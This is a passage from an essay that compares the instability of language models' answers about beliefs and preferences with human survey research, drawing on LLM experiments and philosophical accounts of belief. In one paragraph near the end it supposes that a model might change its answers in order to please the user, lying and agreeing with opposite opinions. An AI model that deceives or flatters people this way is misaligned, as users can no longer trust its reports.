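In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder kept the description of each case fixed and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about it five times without committing to a number. They then started five separate runs from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each run. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 probabilities per model and domain.

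About half the variation in the reports on a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. In a further test with all 16 requests, two answers given after the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than two answers given after different pieces. The case description was identical throughout, so the difference must come from the written reasoning rather than from reactions to the description. If the reasoning ends with the conclusion that a player is acting suspiciously, that conclusion is likely to affect every later answer.

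Answers that followed different pieces of reasoning still predicted each other to some extent, so the runs had something in common. But some of a model's instability on such questions may arise because it reasons its way to different estimates in different runs. Each run can then be internally consistent but conflict with the others. A researcher who sees only the final answers could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model has no view.

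### Fitting preferences instead of beliefs

Researchers can use a similar method to study preferences, which are closer to the attitudes that survey researchers study. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. The model had to say which outcome it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, in most experiments ten times at temperature 1, and combined the answers.

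They assumed that a model's liking for an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. If outcomes *x* and *y* have averages μ*x* and μ*y* and variances σ*x*² and σ*y*², the model prefers *x* with probability

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

where Φ(*d*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *d*. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model picks the better-liked outcome 76% of the time, and two independent answers differ 36% of the time.

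The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers, say, a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot and the parrot to the kayak. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted preferences correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back. It is therefore hard to argue that these choices are arbitrary, although the paper's subtitle refers to a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour.

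Mazeika and colleagues offer an explanation of letter effects that is relevant to the experiments in the previous section. They infer that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first, but it consistently took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. As further evidence, they report that averaging over both orders makes the fitted preferences much better at predicting held-back choices.

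The example suggests that a model can show a letter effect and still have a preference between the car and other sums of money. But it doesn't show that the model is using "A" to express anything. A small, constant pull towards the first option would also decide close choices and be outweighed by strong preferences, and averaging over the orders would remove that pull just as well.

### How stable the fitted preferences are

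Mazeika and colleagues tested their results by translating the questions into other languages, rephrasing them, adding typos, changing the option labels and placing the questions after long software logs. The fitted preferences of GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated highly across all these changes. But the outcomes ranged from an asteroid hitting the Earth to receiving $10, and with a range that wide, correlations can stay high even if the order of similar outcomes changes a lot.

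The paper's best-known claim depends on finer differences. The researchers fitted curves to GPT-4o's preferences about different numbers of lives and calculated that it was willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model never made such a trade. The researchers inferred the figure from many choices between "A" and "B", and their standard question was which state of the world the model would prefer, not whom it would save.

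Khan and colleagues tested the claim by giving GPT-4o the option of answering that it had no preference. They asked about every pair of 11 countries from the original analysis. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o ranked lives in some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair. They conclude that the apparent preferences are largely constructed in response to the question format.

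That conclusion goes somewhat too far. In the marijuana experiment, many people also moved to the middle answer when interviewers offered it, but this didn't show that their leanings on the shorter scale were arbitrary. GPT-4o may lean slightly towards some countries and still choose "No preference" when it can, or its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal. Still, we could expect a model with a settled ten-to-one preference to show it at least once across all the pairs. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure itself.

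Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested exchange rates in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They gave five models the same choices either on their own or as part of a task: writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Across 50 outcomes, the models' ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed broadly the same, but the ranking within a kind often changed. The median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one country as worth one in another when asked the question on its own, a shift of that size would change the ten to about four or about 25.

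A separate part of the study asked the models to compare countries, for example on which had "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. For each model, 60 comparisons tested whether its answers differed between two tasks. The difference was significant in 33 of them for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, and in 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest. This seems to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's finding that framing effects fade in stronger models. One possible reason is that more capable models are better at adapting to what people would normally write in a Reddit post or a school essay. Another is that their answers may be less random, which would make a shift of the same size easier to detect.

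Trhlik and colleagues argue that a task, unlike a persona, does not change who the model is supposed to be. This is doubtful for the video script, since they say the model has to speak as the user who will deliver it. A speechwriter who praises different countries in different speeches has not necessarily changed her own preferences. Adapting to an audience is a less convincing explanation for differences in answers about life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still differed significantly there in six of ten comparisons between tasks, though some of the countries may have been close enough for small shifts to change their order.

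Models can also give inconsistent exact amounts when they estimate what somebody else wants. If a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, exchanging the second for the first should be worth $20 to them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked models' estimates of what people would pay against requirements like this, and concluded that no single set of values could faithfully summarise the estimates.

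## Arguments from unstable answers to absent belief

The inference stated at the start runs from unstable answers to missing belief, on the premise that whoever believes something gives the same answer to equivalent questions. The obvious objection is that people don't do so either. Set out in steps, this parity argument is:

1. People also change their answers when an equivalent question has a different wording or order.
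2. If such changes showed that a respondent has no belief, people would have no beliefs about the matters in these surveys.
3. People do have beliefs about many of those matters.
4. So such changes do not show that a respondent has no belief, whether the respondent is a person or a model.

If the third step is right, the strict form of the inference fails. This removes one reason for denying that models believe anything, but it doesn't support the claim that they do, since tossing a coin also produces unstable answers.

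### The sceptic's better argument

Most researchers who argue from inconsistency make a weaker claim, that unstable behaviour should lower our confidence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this the robustness strategy. They illustrate it with a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor thought the student did well because he understood arithmetic, but the other results make cheating or memorised answers a better explanation. Similarly, if a model succeeds at a task but fails when an irrelevant detail changes, the ability it seemed to have may not be the best explanation of its success.

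Tomer Ullman made this kind of argument in 2023 about puzzles that require working out what another person believes. Models stopped solving the puzzles after small changes to them. Other researchers have looked for incoherence in models' choices and estimates. Smolin and Wilder cite work by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz on models' contradictory actions under different framings, by Arka Pal and colleagues on actions that don't match models' stated beliefs, and by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths on estimates that break the rules of probability.

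In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reject several well-known arguments against the view that language models have minds, but call instability potentially the most serious threat to it. They credit the point to Murray Shanahan and others. We recognise a goal by seeing someone pursue it in different ways as circumstances change. If a model seems to switch goals when a prompt is slightly reworded, it is hard to say what goal it had.

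Of these findings, the mismatch between stated beliefs and actions is the strongest evidence against the idea that models have beliefs. People who say "yes" to one wording and "no" to another may still act consistently, and we could then infer what they think from their actions. If their actions also conflict with their words, we lose that evidence. Violations of the rules of probability are weaker evidence, because people violate them constantly. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about either.

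### People who lack the belief too

Converse would have rejected the third step of the parity argument for many people on many questions. He thought fewer than one American in five had a real opinion on who should run power and housing. If he was right, unstable answers on that question usually came from people with no attitude, and the parallel suggests that models have none either.

The parity argument is open to this reply unless it uses examples of people who clearly have a view and still change their answers. The wording and order experiments provide better examples than the panel studies. Replacing "forbid" with "allow" changed the answers of people who were certain of their view almost as much as the answers of people who were uncertain. In the oil experiment, the share of very certain people who chose an answer roughly doubled when they heard it last. It would be strange to say that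 all these people had no opinion. Certainty does not prove a lasting belief, as Graham's work on false answers showed, but measures of certainty and importance do predict how long attitudes last.

Many of the models' failures involve changes of wording, order or letters, while Kang's model hardly ever changed its answer to the identical question. So the parity between people and models is strongest for the kind of instability that sceptics most often cite against models, and weakest when the same question is repeated, where Converse's explanation still has some support.

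Converse also made his claim one issue at a time, so even if a model's answers about Gordon Brown are arbitrary, it may have a belief about a patient's kidneys. Concluding that models believe nothing would require similar failures on every subject, and Smolin and Wilder's results on kidney disease make that unlikely for capable models.

Understanding addition is a single ability that should work on any teacher's test, so when the student in the arithmetic example fails one test, that casts doubt on the student's results on the others. Lacking an opinion about power stations doesn't cast doubt on anyone's ability to have opinions. The robustness strategy therefore suits skills, such as working out what other people believe, better than it suits particular beliefs.

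### Evidence apart from the answers

Another reply to the parity argument is that we know people have beliefs without asking them survey questions. The school teacher who changed his answer about government services presumably turns up at the right school each morning, remembers what his pupils did last week, and would look for his keys where he thinks he left them. One odd answer hardly affects our confidence that he has many beliefs, but we start with much less evidence that a model has any.

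This reply is sound, and a calculation shows how much it can matter. If a respondent without a belief is three times as likely to change answers as one with a belief, an observer who was 99% sure that a person had a view should still be 97% sure after seeing a change, while an observer who was 50% sure that a model had one should fall to 25% on the same evidence. Three to one is roughly the ratio between someone who answers by tossing a coin and someone who gives their favoured answer nine times in ten.

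But the difference comes from what they thought beforehand, so the sceptic has to defend that starting point separately. Grzankowski and colleagues think we should start by taking models' apparent beliefs seriously. They borrow Stevan Harnad's example of a lifelong pen-pal. We would not need to see him to conclude that he had a mind, and it would be arbitrary to change our view only because he turned out to be a machine. They accept that further evidence can overturn this conclusion, as it did for people taken in by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s.

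The pen-pal example is less favourable to models than it looks, because a lifetime of letters would show whether the writer's opinions stayed consistent from year to year, and a chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has not passed that test. But a person with severe amnesia can't pass it either and still has beliefs, so a model's lack of memory between conversations limits the evidence that it has beliefs more than it suggests that it has none.

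Models do provide some evidence through their actions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, the decisions of capable models followed their estimates of how likely something was. Goldstein and Levinstein point to a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues in which models played economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. The older of two ChatGPT versions made more generous offers as proposer after it had played as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such adjustments show an ability to plan around other players. This one might show that if the model had learned what it is like to receive a mean offer. But it is also an order effect, since an earlier task changed the response to a later one, and a sceptic could cite the same result as evidence of instability.

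For many survey topics, people's actions provide little evidence either. Hardly anyone does anything about foreign aid except answer questions on it. The evidence that people have beliefs in general is overwhelming, but it doesn't show whether a particular person has a view on foreign aid, which is the question Converse's argument addresses.

### Letters and typing errors

Models also respond to changes that should mean nothing to a person, such as the swapped letters in Kang's experiment and the typing errors in Tjuatja and colleagues' experiment. Human framing effects can usually be explained by what the person thinks, for example that "forbid" sounds harsher, but the letter beside an answer gives people no reason to prefer it.

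The difference is real but not absolute. People are also affected by an answer's place in a list, which is just as irrelevant as its letter, and they make mistakes that look like careless pattern-matching. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the Moses illusion, in which people who know the story of Noah answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They compare it with a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy hurt in a crash because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models still gave that answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. Both mistakes show that a familiar pattern can override what the respondent knows, though Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the surgeon mistake.

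They also use Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the knowledge or ability a speaker has, and performance, what the speaker produces. Models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few chunks of text rather than as separate letters. The mistake has more to do with how they receive the word than with how well they count. A preference for the letter A could similarly be a fault in how a model selects its reply that doesn't affect its view of the question.

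Whether that is plausible depends on how strongly the model prefers the letter compared with how strongly it prefers the answer itself. Suppose the letter A multiplies the odds of whichever answer it stands for by 20. The table shows how often a model would change its answer when the letters are swapped. The last two columns compare two ways of predicting its answers, averaged over both arrangements of the letters.

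| Chance of "yes" without any letter effect | Answers differ after swapping letters | Correct if we always predict "yes" | Correct if we always predict A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 50% | 95% |
| 75% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| 95% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 99.5% | 9% | 95% | 55% |

In the third row, a model with a strong lean towards "yes" changes its answer half the time when the letters are swapped, so frequent changes don't show that the content of the question made no difference. A nearly even average can also hide a moderate lean. In the second row, the average over the two arrangements is only 56% "yes", although the content alone would have produced 75%.

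Still, the sceptic is right about the first two rows. If the letter predicts a model's answers much better than any opinion does, attributing the opinion to the model explains very little. The sceptic can also fairly treat such a result as worse than a human wording effect of the same size, because the letter has nothing to do with the subject of the question. The conclusion then applies to questions where the letter outweighs other influences on the answer. Even in the same small model, Kang found that swapping letters made little difference on some questions, such as those about affirmative action.

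### Why steady answers are not enough

Stable answers don't prove that a belief is present. A model can repeat itself because its temperature is set to 0 or because it was trained to refuse political questions, and Kang's model was saturated even where its answer depended on a letter.

Too much stability can even be a reason to doubt that a respondent believes something. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a person believes something only if he can revise that belief in response to strong contrary evidence. She reasons that believers ought to revise their beliefs in such cases, and that nobody can be obliged to do what he can't do. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this condition rules out belief in language models, whose parameters don't change after training. They argue that a model can still adapt to new information within a conversation, so it could have beliefs there that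 respond to evidence, even if it loses them afterwards.

A useful test must therefore include both kinds of change. Suppose a model says that a patient probably has kidney disease. If it believes this, swapping the answer letters or rewording the question should make little difference, while adding a normal laboratory result should make a large one. A model that ignored both changes would seem to be repeating a fixed answer, and one that reacted equally to both would seem unable to distinguish relevant changes from irrelevant ones. Smolin and Wilder's design covers part of this, but not the swapped letters.

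### Belief as a stored representation

How much unstable answers show about belief depends partly on what a belief is. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor held that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in reasoning and action. On this view, a person either has such a state or does not, and a survey answer is an indirect and possibly faulty sign of it.

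This fits Achen's explanation of human instability best, because it allows for a fixed attitude behind varying answers. It also makes sense of the disagreement between Achen and Converse, because people in the split public and the error-prone public would have different things stored in their heads, even though researchers could not tell them apart from three survey waves.

With models, researchers can look for the stored state directly. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which a small language model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers trained a second program, a probe, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

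A probe might pick up information that the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers can alter the internal state that seems to represent a square on the board and check whether the model's next move changes to fit the altered board. If it does, the state affects what the model does. This evidence doesn't depend on the model answering rephrased questions the same way, so on this view a model could have a real belief and still give unstable answers.

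This evidence helps only so far, because an internal map of a game board is very different from a view on government spending. Goldstein and Levinstein also ask whether an internal state can count as a belief if it does not steadily guide behaviour across different prompts. Unstable answers therefore also raise doubt about whether the state plays the role of a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that even the standard examples of finding an internal state and checking whether it fills that role are open to doubt. Researchers also dispute claims to have found an internal marker that separates what a model treats as true from what it treats as false.

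The view also leaves open what a state must do to count as a belief. According to Grzankowski and colleagues, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that discomfort at contrary evidence is part of belief. Models may not meet that requirement, however stable their answers are. Grzankowski and colleagues propose a less demanding kind of state, "F-belief" (after Fodor), which has the right content and effects but may lack the feelings and self-awareness that accompany human belief. Their working hypothesis is that models sometimes have such states.

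On a representationalist view, the woman with ten considerations about government spending may have stored beliefs that the schools are short of money and that taxes are high. But she has no stored verdict on whether the government should spend more. She works one out each time she is asked, so her answer to the survey question need not express a belief she had before the interviewer called.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

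Other philosophers identify belief with being disposed to behave as if something were true. In Eric Schwitzgebel's version, a belief is a cluster of dispositions, including what a person would say, do, infer and feel in various circumstances. Someone who believes that the bridge is safe would say so if asked, walk across it without hesitation, and be surprised if it collapsed.

People often have some of these dispositions without the others. A man might sincerely say that a bridge is safe but always take a longer route to avoid it. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between", meaning that it isn't quite right to say either that the man believes the bridge is safe or that he doesn't. Once we have described how he talks, acts and feels, there is no further fact about whether he believes it that a better survey could reveal.

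Zaller and Feldman's theory fits this account well. We need not decide whether the woman is really for or against more spending, because both tendencies belong to her. Whether her considerations amount to a belief is then a matter of degree. If she had nine reasons on one side and one on the other, she would behave in nearly every way like someone with a settled opinion, while five on each side would make her a clear in-between case. Smith likewise suspected that Converse had divided a continuum into two groups.

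A model's changed answer is then one departure from a pattern. If the model says "yes" to most wordings, acts on "yes" in related tasks and draws the right conclusions from it, a different answer to one wording means only that it fits the pattern slightly less well. But if a model picks whichever option is labelled A, its disposition has little to do with believing that Tony Blair is honest.

Schwitzgebel includes feelings in the pattern, which makes a full match harder for models. If a model feels nothing, it won't feel the surprise that normally comes with finding the bridge in the river, and at best it fits the part of the pattern that concerns speech, action and inference. It would be in-between for a reason unrelated to unstable answers. People disagree about how much the missing feelings should count, and more survey experiments won't settle that.

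### Belief as what best predicts behaviour

On a third account, called interpretationism, a respondent has a belief if attributing it helps enough in predicting and explaining what the respondent does. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders. Smolin and Wilder start from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that very simple creatures could have beliefs on this view, which doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. They think this makes it possible to attribute beliefs to models without first settling whether models have either. Critics see such minimal requirements as a weakness. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a very undemanding account might count a chess computer as a believer, and the risk calculator that predicts kidney disease raises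 the same problem.

Jenke and King's explanation of human instability suits interpretationism, which would count a store of considerations as a belief to the extent that it makes someone predictable. On their account, knowing a person's degree of belief lets us predict how often he will give each answer, though not which one he will give today. If he picks his favoured answer 87% of the time, saying that he prefers it helps us predict his answers, but if he picks each answer half the time whatever the wording, attributing a preference adds nothing, and we might as well call the answer a nonattitude, in Converse's term.

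In the letter example, "it believes yes" predicts the model's answers better than "it picks A" when the content of the question influences them more than the letter does, and worse when it influences them less. The threshold is in the third row of the table above, where the two predict equally well. Interpretationists can therefore accept the sceptic's conclusion on some questions and reject it on others, without deciding whether models have beliefs in general.

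On this account, we also have to attribute beliefs and desires together, because an action reveals a belief only if we know what the agent wants. Goldstein and Levinstein use this to suggest two ways a model could be stable despite its unstable answers.

One explanation for the changed answers is that the model has a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and says whatever serves it. If so, the changed answers are a sign of lying, which requires beliefs. This might explain why a model agrees with two people who hold opposite opinions. It doesn't explain why swapping A and B reverses an answer, since no user is more pleased by one letter than by another.

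The other is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while an instance in another conversation is trying to write a good poem. This works well for tasks, and it fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that different pieces of reasoning lead the same model to different estimates. But it works badly for answer letters, because it would imply that an instance reading "A for yes" believes Blair is honest and an instance reading "B for yes" believes he isn't. We would have to look at the letters to predict either answer, and after that the supposed belief would add nothing to the prediction.

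### Answers that are not reports of belief

All of these arguments treat a survey answer as an attempt to say what the respondent thinks. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 draft paper, argues that this is often wrong. It applies the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which describes what people do with words besides stating facts, such as promising, greeting or insulting. On this view, a survey is a restricted conversation, and people use the few answers available for several purposes.

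Cheering for one's own side is the best-studied example. Political loyalty affects people's answers even when they only have to say which of two photographs shows more people. After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans who had voted by post told interviewers that they had voted in person. Other respondents give joke answers to absurd questions, which makes conspiracy theories look more popular than they are.

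Researchers disagree about what people are thinking when they give partisan answers. Respondents may know the truth and misreport it to support their party. Or they may work out an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and sincerely reach the one that suits their side because their party is foremost in their mind. *How We Do Things with Surveys* calls the second process "congenial inference", and it is close to Zaller and Feldman's theory. Paying people for correct answers reduces partisan differences, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because the money might lead people either to stop misreporting or to think of different things.

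Either way, answers are less closely tied to beliefs than the original inference assumes. A person with a steady belief can give changing answers because he cheers for his party in one survey and reports his belief in another, and a person who always cheers can give steady answers on a subject he has never thought about. The draft's account should not be applied to every partisan answer, however, because Graham concluded that people who tell pollsters the 2020 election was stolen do believe it.

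*How We Do Things with Surveys* answers the objection that most people respond quickly and without planning by noting that people don't plan to greet each other either, and that some false answers follow a pattern. For example, educated people are more likely to claim falsely that they voted, probably because they feel more strongly that they ought to have. This shows that social pressure affects some answers, but not how much of ordinary response instability comes from people switching between one act and another. People have little reason to switch within a few minutes in the same survey.

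A model that answers in a role is a clearer case. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand the difference between asserting a sentence and merely saying it. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". This could be true, but it sounds absurd as an assertion, because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it. The absurdity disappears if a pupil reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and then adds the rest as her own comment.

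Twelve models mostly recognised the difference. When the speaker was reading aloud, their acceptance of such sentences rose by 53 percentage points if they reasoned first and by 40 if they did not, while their acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points respectively. But Zheng and colleagues found that the models did not reach these judgements by working out what the speaker believed. The models' written reasoning suggests that they recalled a rule about Moore's paradox, and some named Moore in more than 89% of cases. The result concerns how models judge other speakers, so it doesn't show that a model's own answers are assertions.

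When Kang told a model to answer as an average American would have in 1997, the model's "yes" was more like an answer a pupil reads from a worksheet than like an assertion. If the model answers differently when given another persona, it has not contradicted itself.

The case of a model that answers without a persona is less clear. Companies train chatbots to speak as a helpful assistant, which one could regard as another role. Philosophers still debate whether a model can assert anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have no literal meaning because it lacks the intentions that meaning requires. Their argument doesn't rely on inconsistency, so it would apply equally to a model that never changed an answer. If they are right, the argument from instability also loses its basis, because two meaningless strings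 of words cannot contradict each other.

*How We Do Things with Surveys* recommends making the intended act explicit. Instead of asking a general question about immigration, a researcher could ask what people personally believe, what position they would defend in public, what most people like them think, or how they would vote. The same could be done with models. If a model's answers to the general question vary because it sometimes gives its own estimate and sometimes describes public opinion, specifying which one the researcher wants should make the answers steadier. It should do little to reduce the effect of swapping the letters A and B, since the model's task is the same either way.
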